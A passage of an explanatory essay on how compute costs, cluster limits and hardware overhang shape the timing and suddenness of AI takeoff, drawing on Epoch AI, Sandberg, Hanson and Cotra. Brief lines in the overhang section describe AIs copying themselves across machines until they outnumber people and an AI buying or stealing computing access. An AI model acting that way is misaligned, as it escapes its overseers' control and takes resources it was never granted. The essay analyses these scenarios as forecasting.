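# Hardware Availability and the Timing of AI Takeoff

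## What hardware an AI system needs, and when a project can afford it

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems need a great deal of computer hardware. A research team may have a design that it expects to surpass every earlier system, but it cannot know whether the design works at full scale until it runs the design on large enough machines. Whether it can get those machines depends on how much computing the design requires and how much the team can afford.

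Whether a project can afford the hardware it needs affects how suddenly AI might advance. *Takeoff* is the period, which may be slow or fast, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A *capability jump* is a rise in measured AI ability much larger than expected from the earlier trend. A jump could follow soon after someone invents a powerful new design if the inventors already own enough hardware to run it. If they need a thousand times more, they have to raise money or wait.

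### Operations, training and inference

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, as the host of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, explains in the episode *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds does 10¹⁸ FLOP of work. People in the field use *compute* to mean either computing work or computing capacity, depending on context.

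A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. *Training* is the computation that sets these parameters. The computer runs the model on some data, measures the error in the output, changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. *Inference* is the computation that runs the finished model to produce output.

Training takes about three times as much compute as inference on the same amount of data. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, explains this rule of thumb. Running a model forward over one item of data, such as a fragment of a word, takes about two operations per parameter. Training also requires working out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward run. Multiplying the training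 compute per item by the number of items gives the compute for the whole run. The rule fails for networks that reuse the same parameters many times.

Most of this work runs on specialised chips. The most familiar is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which, as USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) explains for readers in the US Congress, can perform many calculations at the same time. Manufacturers quote a peak speed for each chip, but training runs fall well short of it because processors spend part of their time waiting for data. The compute in a run is therefore:

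**run time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation**

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI suggests assuming 0.3 for large language models when no better estimate is available, although some developers have reported figures above 0.5.

Training runs rarely exceed six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, because the hardware and methods risk becoming obsolete before the run ends. On the podcast AXRP, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, compared this to the sequencing of human DNA, where a later project with better technology overtook one that had started years earlier. A team with few chips can therefore only partly make up for them by training longer, and developers have grown their runs mainly by adding chips. The first transformer, the design behind today's language models, was trained in 2017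 on 8 GPUs for 12 hours. Meta later trained its Llama 3.1 model on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months.

### Why a million scattered chips are not a cluster

A *cluster* is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one training run. They need this networking because they are all adjusting the same model. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article for general readers in Transformer, describes how the chips process a batch of data, make a small improvement to the model, and share that improvement with one another before going on. They repeat this several times a second. When a model is too large for one chip, developers also split it across several, which then have to exchange intermediate results within each step.

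Ordinary home internet connections are far too slow for training a large model across many computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 million bits a second. Sending and receiving one full update, at 32 bits per parameter, would take about eight days. Training the model took some 235,000 updates, so the run would last about 5,000 years. Adding more homes would not shorten the run, because every computer would still have to exchange the whole update.

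Developers can reduce communication between sites. In one method, DiLoCo, each site adjusts the model up to 500 times before merging its results with the others, and the finished model is only slightly worse. The loss grows with the number of sites, however. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a centralised run. Developers can also compress the updates, but this reduces quality further.

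Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet at the scale of the leading models is probably feasible, and that the harder problem is gathering enough machines. It draws a comparison with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and was, at its peak, faster than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. A hundred days at that speed would provide about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, but less than that used for frontier models in 2025.

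A cluster does not have to be in one building. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates a single training run across a dozen large sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Unlike a million home computers, such sites have a small number of very large blocks of chips connected by fast dedicated links.

Even on a well-built cluster, communication delays limit how much computation a training run can do in a given time. Larger models generally need more successive updates, and no update can finish faster than signals pass between chips. In its study of data movement, Epoch AI estimated that three-month runs would start to lose efficiency beyond about 2×10²⁸ FLOP and would be impossible beyond about 2×10³¹ FLOP without changes in hardware or method. Both limits are well above the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs of 2025 likely passed, according to Inside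 Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Inference is much easier than training to spread across separate machines. Copies of a finished model can answer different questions without exchanging data, although each copy of a very large model may need several linked chips. The decentralised-training company Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines to generate practice answers for its model INTELLECT-2. Hardware that is useless for training a system may therefore still be able to run it.

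### The affordability condition

A training run becomes affordable at the first date when:

**price-performance × budget ≥ compute required**

*Price-performance* is how much computing one dollar buys, measured in FLOP per dollar. The budget is what the project will spend on the run itself, excluding salaries, experiments and failed attempts. The calculation is direct if the project rents chips by the hour. If it buys them, price-performance also depends on how long they stay in use, since a chip that works for twice as long performs twice as many operations for the same purchase price.

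Three things can bring the date forward. Better or cheaper chips raise price-performance, backers can increase the budget, and better algorithms improve *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning that they need less compute to reach a given level of ability. These changes can happen at different paces. Chips improve with each product generation, while a board or government can multiply a budget in one decision, and a single research idea may suddenly reduce the compute required. Budgets have mattered most so far. Sevilla told AXRP that most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending, and that hardware efficiency, which improved by around 35 per cent a year, contributed far less.

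Some round numbers, chosen only for easy arithmetic, show how hardware price-performance, budgets and algorithms combine. Suppose a design needs 10²⁸ FLOP, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the project has $10 million. The project can buy 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousandth of what it needs. Suppose also that price-performance doubles every two years, the budget doubles every year, and better algorithms halve the requirement every year. Closing the gap takes about ten doublings, which would take twenty years with better chips alone, ten years with either bigger budgets or better algorithms alone, and four years with all three together.

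| Year | FLOP per dollar | Budget | FLOP the project can buy | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×10¹⁸ | $10 million | 1×10²⁵ | 1×10²⁸ |
| 2 | 2×10¹⁸ | $40 million | 8×10²⁵ | 2.5×10²⁷ |
| 4 | 4×10¹⁸ | $160 million | 6.4×10²⁶ | 6.3×10²⁶ |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses the same relation as two conversions. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, where *f*ₕ represents the price-performance of hardware. Those operations yield a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ represents algorithmic efficiency. Performance is therefore *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), and both functions improve over time. The compute required is the smallest *b* that reaches the desired *p*.

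As a result, the price of any fixed level of performance falls, so more projects can reach it, and the same budget buys higher performance than before. The biggest spender therefore tends to reach each new level first, and others follow as the price drops. This drop can be steep. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

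Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a well-known forecast on this condition in 2020. It concerned software with as much impact on the world as the industrial revolution, as Cotra explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, one half of the forecast estimates the compute needed to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and the other projects when a developer could afford that much. Cotra counted algorithmic progress in the second half, as if it increased the compute that money can buy. Counting it in the first half would give the same result, because a tenfold cut in the compute required has the same effect as a tenfold increase in the compute available.

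Such forecasts can also depend heavily on one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, reports a check of Cotra's inputs, and those of a 2023 successor model by Tom Davidson, against later data. Both forecasters came close on spending and hardware prices, but they expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and it improved by about 200 per cent. Replacing the assumed rates with the measured ones moved Davidson's date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. Most of that change came from algorithmic efficiency, and the rest came from smaller errors in the same direction.

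Meeting the condition makes a run possible but does not guarantee that it will succeed. Pilz and colleagues note that a project also needs enough data and researchers skilled enough to manage a very large run. They also distinguish performance, which is measured directly, such as by how well a model predicts the next word, from capabilities, which are the real-world problems it can solve. Performance rises continuously with compute, but a capability such as writing working programs may emerge abruptly. A project may therefore know what performance its money will buy without knowing what the system will be able to do, and steady growth in compute does not rule out a sudden jump in capabilities.

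### Existing, affordable and obtainable hardware

The affordability condition takes for granted that someone will supply the hardware at the going price. That is a reasonable assumption for a small order and a doubtful one for a run that needs a noticeable share of the world's chips. It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- *Existing* hardware is every suitable chip in the world, whoever owns it.
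- *Affordable* hardware is what a project's budget would buy at current prices.
- *Obtainable* hardware is what the project can actually get: chips with power and network connections, free for the months that the run will take.

No single project can expect to use all the chips that exist. Sevilla told AXRP that this is because rival developers want chips for their own runs and companies use many of their chips for inference. The use of chips for inference favours large owners, because a company that already runs a big fleet can divert chips from serving customers to a promising experiment, while a newcomer with the same amount of money has to find someone to sell it chips.

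Even a project with enough money cannot always get hardware promptly. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Forecasts Show Data Center Crunch Persisting Into 2026* (2025) reported that Microsoft was restricting new subscriptions to its cloud service in Northern Virginia and Texas because many of its US data-centre regions were short of space or servers. The shortage continued a year later, when The Business Index's *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (2026) reported that the company had admitted turning away paying customers for lack of room. Chips that a company has already bought can also sit unused until it has somewhere to plug them in. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* notes that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had named electricity and ready-to-use buildings as limits on how quickly the company could deploy chips.

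A run therefore has to meet a second condition. The number of chips the project can get in one cluster, multiplied by their useful speed and the longest practical run time, must reach the compute required. In the example above, the project could afford its run of 6.3×10²⁶ FLOP in year four. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the run lasts 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, the project needs about 63,000 chips in one cluster. If its suppliers can deliver only a tenth of them, the same run would take more than three years, and the project would probably do better to wait for more chips.

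## Whether the hardware or the software arrives last

An AI system needs both a working program and affordable hardware to run it, so it can't arrive until both are available. A system is *hardware-limited* if its software is ready before any project can afford enough hardware, and *software-limited* if the hardware is affordable before anyone knows how to write the program. The order matters because computers keep getting cheaper while researchers search for the software. If the search takes decades, the finished program could run on far more hardware than it needs, and its effects could be much more sudden.

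### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined what follows from this order. "Singularity" is a loose term for a period of extremely fast change driven by machine intelligence. They began with an argument that several prominent writers on AI, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI theorist Ray Solomonoff, had made in one version or another:

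1. Hardware will go on improving exponentially, so processing power greater than the human brain's will be cheap within a few decades.
2. Once it is cheap, someone will probably write the software for human-level AI, and then for superhuman AI, within another two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Sandberg set out the reasoning in a blog post about their conference talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). The post gives slightly different dates, with cheap human-level processors by about 2040 and human-level AI within 30 years of that. It adds a further step, an *intelligence explosion* by 2070. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this idea in 1965, as Yudkowsky (2013) recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design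 a better machine, which could then do the same.

Sandberg considered the hardware forecast plausible. He found the intelligence explosion moderately plausible, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics such as the philosopher David Chalmers usually attacked the step from cheap hardware to working software, because people can own a powerful computer without knowing how to program it.

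Much of the talk therefore dealt with how much hardware had helped AI. Sandberg's post describes the link as weak in many fields, although better hardware had brought some impressive gains in chess, text processing and computer vision. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as dramatically. Better software often seemed to produce larger improvements than better hardware.

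Their explanation was that AI research has serial bottlenecks, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. Important algorithmic ideas are rare. Experiments take time to design and run, and researchers cannot move on until they have the results. Hiring more people does not help much, since 10,000 researchers working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 working for ten. If AI depends on steps like these, progress will be slow and intermittent however cheap computers become.

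Some of this evidence now looks dated. Language models improve steadily with training compute, so the link between hardware and ability is stronger than it appeared in 2010. Algorithmic efficiency has also improved quickly, which suggests that progress does not depend on rare ideas that take decades to arrive. Software could still be a bottleneck, but only for some particular ability that current methods cannot reach.

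### Why a late arrival would be more sudden

More hardware makes an AI more effective because its owners can run it faster, run a larger version, or run more copies at once. How abruptly the first human-level system changes the world therefore depends partly on how much spare hardware is available when it arrives.

If the software is easy, someone will build the system as soon as the richest project can afford to run it, on that period's equivalent of a top supercomputer or Google's servers. The project will have little capacity to spare for a second copy. Further growth will have to wait for more hardware, so an intelligence explosion would begin at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to double in capacity every couple of years.

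If the software is hard to develop, hardware passes the level that a human-level AI needs and continues to improve. When researchers find the missing ideas, they can immediately run many copies of the AI. Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, that pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one, and that it seems hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

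Sandberg considered the sharp case dangerous. After years of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared, and developers would have little time to make the systems safe. The large advantage of being first would also tempt developers to cut corners. Governments would have little reason to maintain expensive protections against something that seemed unlikely.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the software is ready early, and the first project able to afford the hardware pays $1 billion to run one copy. If the software instead arrives 15 years later, and price-performance grows in the meantime at a continuous rate of 28 per cent a year, doubling about every two and a half years, then it increases by a factor of *e*^(0.28 × 15) = *e*^4.2, or about 67. The same $1 billion would then run about 67 copies.

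| Delay in the software | Cost of one copy | Copies that $1 billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 1 |
| 5 years | $247 million | 4 |
| 10 years | $61 million | 16 |
| 15 years | $15 million | 67 |
| 25 years | $0.9 million | 1,100 |

Sixty-seven additional human-level workers would not transform an economy, but many more organisations can pay $15 million than $1 billion, so the total number of copies could be much larger. The calculation also depends on hardware improving throughout the delay. If price-performance stopped growing, $1 billion would still run only one copy after a 15-year delay in the software.

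Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had made a similar point about uploads, which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. Hanson argued that if politics delayed the technology, computers would keep improving, so uploads would be cheaper to copy and to run at high speed when the delay ended. The transition might then be more sudden. It would also be more unequal, because copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job before later ones could compete.

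Hanson expected that a delay would make the arrival of nanotechnology able to assemble objects from individual atoms less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would improve in the meantime and narrow the gap between the two. Delay can have the opposite effect on uploads, because faster computers make an upload more powerful once it exists but do not do its work beforehand.

Two essays published on the same day in November 2008 illustrate how much depends on the price of the first system. In James Miller's *Billion Dollar Bots*, the first brain emulation runs on hardware worth billions of dollars, perhaps at a tenth of human speed. It has little practical use, but everyone expects the cost to fall, so the world has years of warning. Miller thought that governments might spend trillions of dollars during those years trying to win the race.

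Carl Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* begins at a later stage, when an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to employ. A government could then give the project a large share of the country's server capacity, enough to run many millions of copies, and have them work on improving the software. The outcome in this case depends on how much hardware the project can obtain as well as on price. A private company with the same program would have to find the machines without attracting a government's attention.

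### Hardware overhang

This situation is usually called *hardware overhang*. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, defines it as one in which large quantities of hardware can be diverted to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists. Hardware already in use, such as a data centre that streams films or runs weaker AI systems, also counts if its owner can switch it over. Without an overhang, the first powerful system would be expensive and stay rare for some time.

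The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped spread the idea. In *Why we need friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) call it "computing overhang" and give the same cause, a long struggle to find the right algorithms while chips continue to improve. AI systems or their owners could then make copies across the available machines until the AIs outnumbered people. The AIs might also run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give this as one of two reasons to expect a rapid shift from human to machine control, along with AI that improves itself.

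Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, from the same year, uses "hardware overhang" for one of the reasons that progress beyond human level might be easy. Existing hardware also matters in Yudkowsky's most sudden scenario, in which an AI buys or steals access to vastly more computing without waiting for new chip factories.

### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

How likely is it that the hardware will come last? Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to answer this for whole brain emulation, the technology that Hanson called uploading. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, to show the range of possible results. In Sandberg's version, emulation becomes possible when four conditions hold:

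1. Enough computing power exists to simulate a brain in sufficient detail.
2. Some project has the budget to buy that much computing power.
3. A scanner can record at least one human brain in that detail.
4. Neuroscientists understand the brain well enough to turn the scan into a working model.

Each run of the model simulates one possible future. It first samples the level of detail at which an emulation must represent the brain, which determines the computing requirement, *C*. The most likely level is a detailed account of the electrical behaviour of neurons. The run then samples a budget, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely. Finally, it samples a curve, *M*(*t*), for the computing power that a dollar buys at time *t*. The curve follows historical data and eventually levels off because physics limits how efficient computers can become.

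Hardware is ready when *M*(*t*) × *B* reaches *C*, which is the affordability condition. Serious work on scanning and interpreting brains begins at a random date within 30 years. Scanning succeeds about ten years later, with a standard deviation of ten years. The date for neuroscience has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg saw no good way to predict progress on such an open-ended problem. Emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates.

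Sandberg ran 100,000 of these scenarios. In the 80 per cent of them in which emulation ever becomes possible, the median date is 2064, and half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. An alternative version uses an older set of data on the history of computing:

| Result | Main version | Older data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
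| Hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |

The main obstacle appears to shift from hardware to neuroscience when the data change, probably mostly because of how the model counts failures. Its figures for how often each technology arrives last seem to cover only futures in which emulation succeeds. With the older data, hardware never suffices in many futures where it would otherwise have arrived last, so those futures drop out of the count. If such failures also count as limited by hardware, hardware is the obstacle in about 65 per cent of all futures in the main version and 67 per cent in the alternative.

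Which technology arrives last affects how much warning people get. If hardware is last, researchers can already emulate small animals and show that the method works, but they cannot yet afford to emulate a human brain. Sandberg expects plenty of warning in this case, although the model does not calculate how many years. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come long after most people had stopped watching the field. The missing knowledge might well have held back mouse emulations too, so there would be no earlier success to serve as a warning. If scanning is last, a few scanned brains might become the templates for a great many emulations.

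Sandberg also measured "overshoot", the number of emulations that $1 million can run on the day emulation becomes possible. At around $1 million each, emulations would start to compete with human workers on cost. When hardware comes last, overshoot is between 0.001 and 1 by definition, because the project has spent between $1 million and $1 billion on a single emulation. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, overshoot can be far larger. The most common results are below 1,000, but the top quarter of the distribution reaches several billion and the top tenth reaches 10¹⁶. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the most extreme values, which occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes late.

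Electricity could make the difference larger. Most of the emulations in the model use much more energy than a biological brain, and some would need more electricity than the whole world produces. A project could therefore buy the computers for an early emulation and still be limited by power. In the late scenarios where neuroscience is the last obstacle, computers have become efficient enough to run emulations on very little power.

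The model only partly supports the rule that early arrivals are gradual and late ones sudden. Arrivals tend to be earlier when scanning or neuroscience comes last than when hardware does, partly because Sandberg assumed that research would begin within 30 years, so the early arrivals are often the sudden ones. Delaying the software still increases the overhang, all else equal, but the date alone is not enough to tell which technology came last.

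A second variation produces the late but smooth arrival that had seemed hard to defend in 2010. When Sandberg replaced the curves that level off with a simple exponential trend, computing improved more slowly in the crucial decades. The median date moved to 2115, hardware usually came last, and overshoot was generally mild. A late and gradual takeoff is therefore coherent if hardware improves slowly.

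Sandberg acknowledges that all of these percentages depend on guesses. The model mostly combines his own estimates of when each technology might arrive, so its results cannot be more reliable than those estimates. In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson objected to two of the model's assumptions. One was that the cost of computing would soon stop falling for good, at a level where brains grown in the womb remained cheaper than artificial ones. The other was that project budgets would never grow, which seemed to imply that the economy would not grow either.

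The budget assumption matters a lot for AI, where spending has contributed more to the growth of training compute than better chips have. A limit of $1 billion is realistic for some scientific projects but not for a technology that governments and large companies expect to be decisive. If the model allowed larger budgets, hardware would be ready sooner, and scanning or neuroscience would more often be the last to arrive.

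### What happened in chess and image recognition

Chess lets us test these ideas on a problem that computers have already mastered. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, under standard tournament time controls. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats this match as the point at which chess programs became superhuman. Deep Blue's algorithms were simple by later standards, and its strength came largely from its hardware, which included 480 chips built only to play chess. *Chess*, a post on the blog Coding Horror, reports that the project went from examining 50,000 positions a second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997. Years after the match, a good home computer of the Core 2 Duo generation could examine only about 4.5 million.

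Better software could have done the same job with far less hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program. The experimenter simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish played older programs and slower versions of itself, controlling its speed by limiting how many positions it could search. The experimenter then compared the results with the speeds of old computers to work out how well Stockfish would have played on them.

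Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at about 68 million instructions per second. The 100-megahertz 486, an ordinary PC processor released in 1994, ran about 70 million. With later algorithms, a desktop computer could therefore have beaten the champion three years before Deep Blue did. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, found that the same program would have a rating of about 3,000 on a standard 1997 PC, above Kasparov's 2,850. At its largest, the gap between old and new software equaled slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

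This result has limits. The experiment kept memory constant, although very old machines had much less. The newer program's advantage shrank on computers older than the 486, because no algorithm can do much with a very slow machine. A chess program based on neural networks lost more of its strength on old hardware than Stockfish did. Stockfish's programmers developed it on modern computers, so the experiment does not show that anyone could have written it in 1994.

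In a sense, the PCs of 1994 already contained a hardware overhang for chess, but it caused no sudden jump. IBM could compensate for weaker algorithms with special chips, so it did not have to wait for better ones. This may happen in other fields too. The longer good software takes to arrive, the more likely someone is to reach the same level of performance with worse software and more hardware. The first successful system will then be expensive, with little capacity to spare.

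People often cite image recognition as an example of hardware arriving last. In 1989, researchers at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. In 2012, a much larger network of the same general type won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and most of the field soon adopted the approach. The method's designers had been waiting for faster chips and for a large enough collection of labelled pictures.

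The example does not fit the theory perfectly. The winning team trained its network in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Any university laboratory could already afford such hardware, and other groups could quickly buy more of it. Although a lack of good enough chips had held the method back for decades, there was still spare capacity when someone combined the chips, the data and several improvements to the software. The result was also a sharp improvement on the previous year's. A technology can therefore be hardware-limited for most of its history and still arrive suddenly, if nobody tries it as soon as it becomes affordable.

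### Would weaker systems use the hardware first?

The main objection to the idea that hardware overhang would cause a sudden jump in ability is that a weaker system would probably use the same hardware a little earlier. Before anyone writes excellent software, someone is likely to write a slightly worse version or train a similar system on poorer data, and an even weaker system will have come before that. Each can use the same cheap computers, so ability should rise in steps rather than in one leap.

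Participants in an online reading group on Bostrom's book raised a related doubt in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*. If hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software, it would be surprising for a project to reach human-level AI without already using a lot of it. One participant also pointed out that an overhang can be used up only once. It could give a new system a large initial boost, but any rapid growth after that would need another cause.

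The usual reply is that the software might depend on a single missing insight. Systems built without it would gain little from more computers, and the first system built with it would gain the full benefit. No slightly weaker system would exist to use the hardware beforehand. The world could then have enormous computing capacity for years and see little result until someone had the insight.

This reply is logically sound, but it changes what has to be shown. One member of the reading group noted that the jump now comes from the insight, and that cheap hardware cannot explain why ability should depend on one insight. An overhang would increase the effect of a breakthrough without making one more likely. Another member thought that such late discoveries were possible but rarely happened on a large scale, and saw no special reason to expect them in AI.

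Brain emulation is probably the best candidate for an all-or-nothing breakthrough. Hanson expected that a brain model with a small but important fault, such as incorrect hormone regulation, would probably go mad. An almost correct emulation might therefore be worth very little. Chess programs, by contrast, improved fairly regularly for decades, and each generation was useful to its makers. The overall performance of language models seems to improve more as chess programs did, although particular capabilities can still emerge abruptly.

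Gradual improvement could also be fast. If hardware is abundant and progress does not depend on a single missing insight, each new version can spread across the available machines without waiting for factories to make more chips. Ability might then rise through many small steps within a year or two. Even without a single large jump, governments and companies would have little time to react.

Shulman and Sandberg compare the hardware available with the hardware needed to *run* an AI, but systems that learn from data must also be trained. A brain emulation has no separate training run, because the scan already contains what the person has learned. *Measuring hardware overhang* points out that neural networks take orders of magnitude more computing to create than to run. A project might wait years for enough hardware to train such a system, and the same machines could then run very many copies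 of it, so even a hardware-limited system could arrive with an overhang.

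## How much computing the first system would take to train and to run

The spare hardware available to a new AI system would depend on how much computing it takes to train the system and to run it. Nobody can measure either amount before the system exists, so forecasters have estimated them from the human brain, from AI models already in use, and from theories about how a more brain-like program might work. Their estimates of the computing needed to run one human-level system range from what a single gaming PC provides to more than any existing data centre could supply.

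### The brain as a yardstick

The brain is the only known example of human-level intelligence, so early forecasters asked how fast a computer would have to be to match it. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. He multiplied the brain's approximately 10¹¹ neurons by about 5,000 connections (synapses) per neuron, around 100 signals a second per synapse, and perhaps 5 bits per signal. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together just to make their signal distinguishable from noise.

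Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina. Computers could find the edges in an image, as the retina does, so he compared the computing this took with the number of neurons doing it. Scaling up to the whole brain gave him 10¹⁴ operations a second, a thousandth of Bostrom's upper figure.

Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer to use such machines. A lack of funding had limited their computing power before. Bostrom quotes Moravec's account of how AI laboratories went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Budgets shrank about as fast as computers became cheaper, so for decades researchers had only about as much computing power as an insect's brain.

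The hardware arrived on schedule. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6×10¹⁴ operations a second but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted several estimates into the hourly price of enough hardware to run one brain:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost per hour in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
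| Moravec, from the retina | 3×10¹³ (converted to FLOP/s) | $3 |
| The futurist Ray Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, neurons as simple spiking units | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | $1 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion |

Grace pointed out that if Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. Moravec also did not expect human-like machines to make economic sense until the hardware cost about $1,000, while Grace expected someone to build one by the time it cost $1 million. That difference alone moves the predicted date by more than ten years.

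Joe Carlsmith made a more careful count in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), Carlsmith assumed that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second and that reproducing each one takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough.

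An H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At peak speed, that is enough for 1.5 million brains at Carlsmith's middle figure, or 15,000 at Bostrom's upper one. Hardware that matches the brain on these estimates has therefore existed for years without leading to human-level AI. The estimates may still be right about how much computing a well-designed program would need, but they don't help predict when someone will write one.

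The brain also provides a way to estimate training requirements. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ FLOP of work in the time a person takes to grow up and learn a profession. GPT-4 (2023) took about twenty times as much to train. Cotra's 2020 forecast treated a human lifetime as the most optimistic of several comparisons. The most pessimistic counted the work of every nervous system in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Others estimated the computing needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size, which depends on how long the system must work at a task before it learns whether it did well. If feedback takes months, each lesson requires months of computing.

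*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) used a median of 10³⁶ FLOP to train the first system with 2020 algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year since then. After five years at that rate, a 2025 training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would be equivalent to about 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median is about eight million times larger.

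The size of the requirement also affects how fast takeoff would be. Davidson estimated the time from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. With a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, he gave a 25 per cent chance that this would take less than a year and a 50 per cent chance that it would take less than three. With a median of 10³¹ FLOP, the chances rose to 40 and 70 per cent. If the requirement were high, developers would already be using a large share of the world's chips as they approached it, so they would have less room to increase their computing suddenly.

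### What the largest current models take

Current models provide a more direct measure because developers have already trained and paid for them. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, which used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Since 2020, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, while the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year.

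Developers seldom publish the training compute of their flagship models, so the figures for 2026 are rougher. Informal estimates for the largest models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, are around 10²⁷ FLOP. This is plausible given the hardware, since an H100 peaks at about 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, and 200,000 of them running at 40 per cent utilisation for three months would do about 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP.

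Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a simple way to turn such figures into money:

**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

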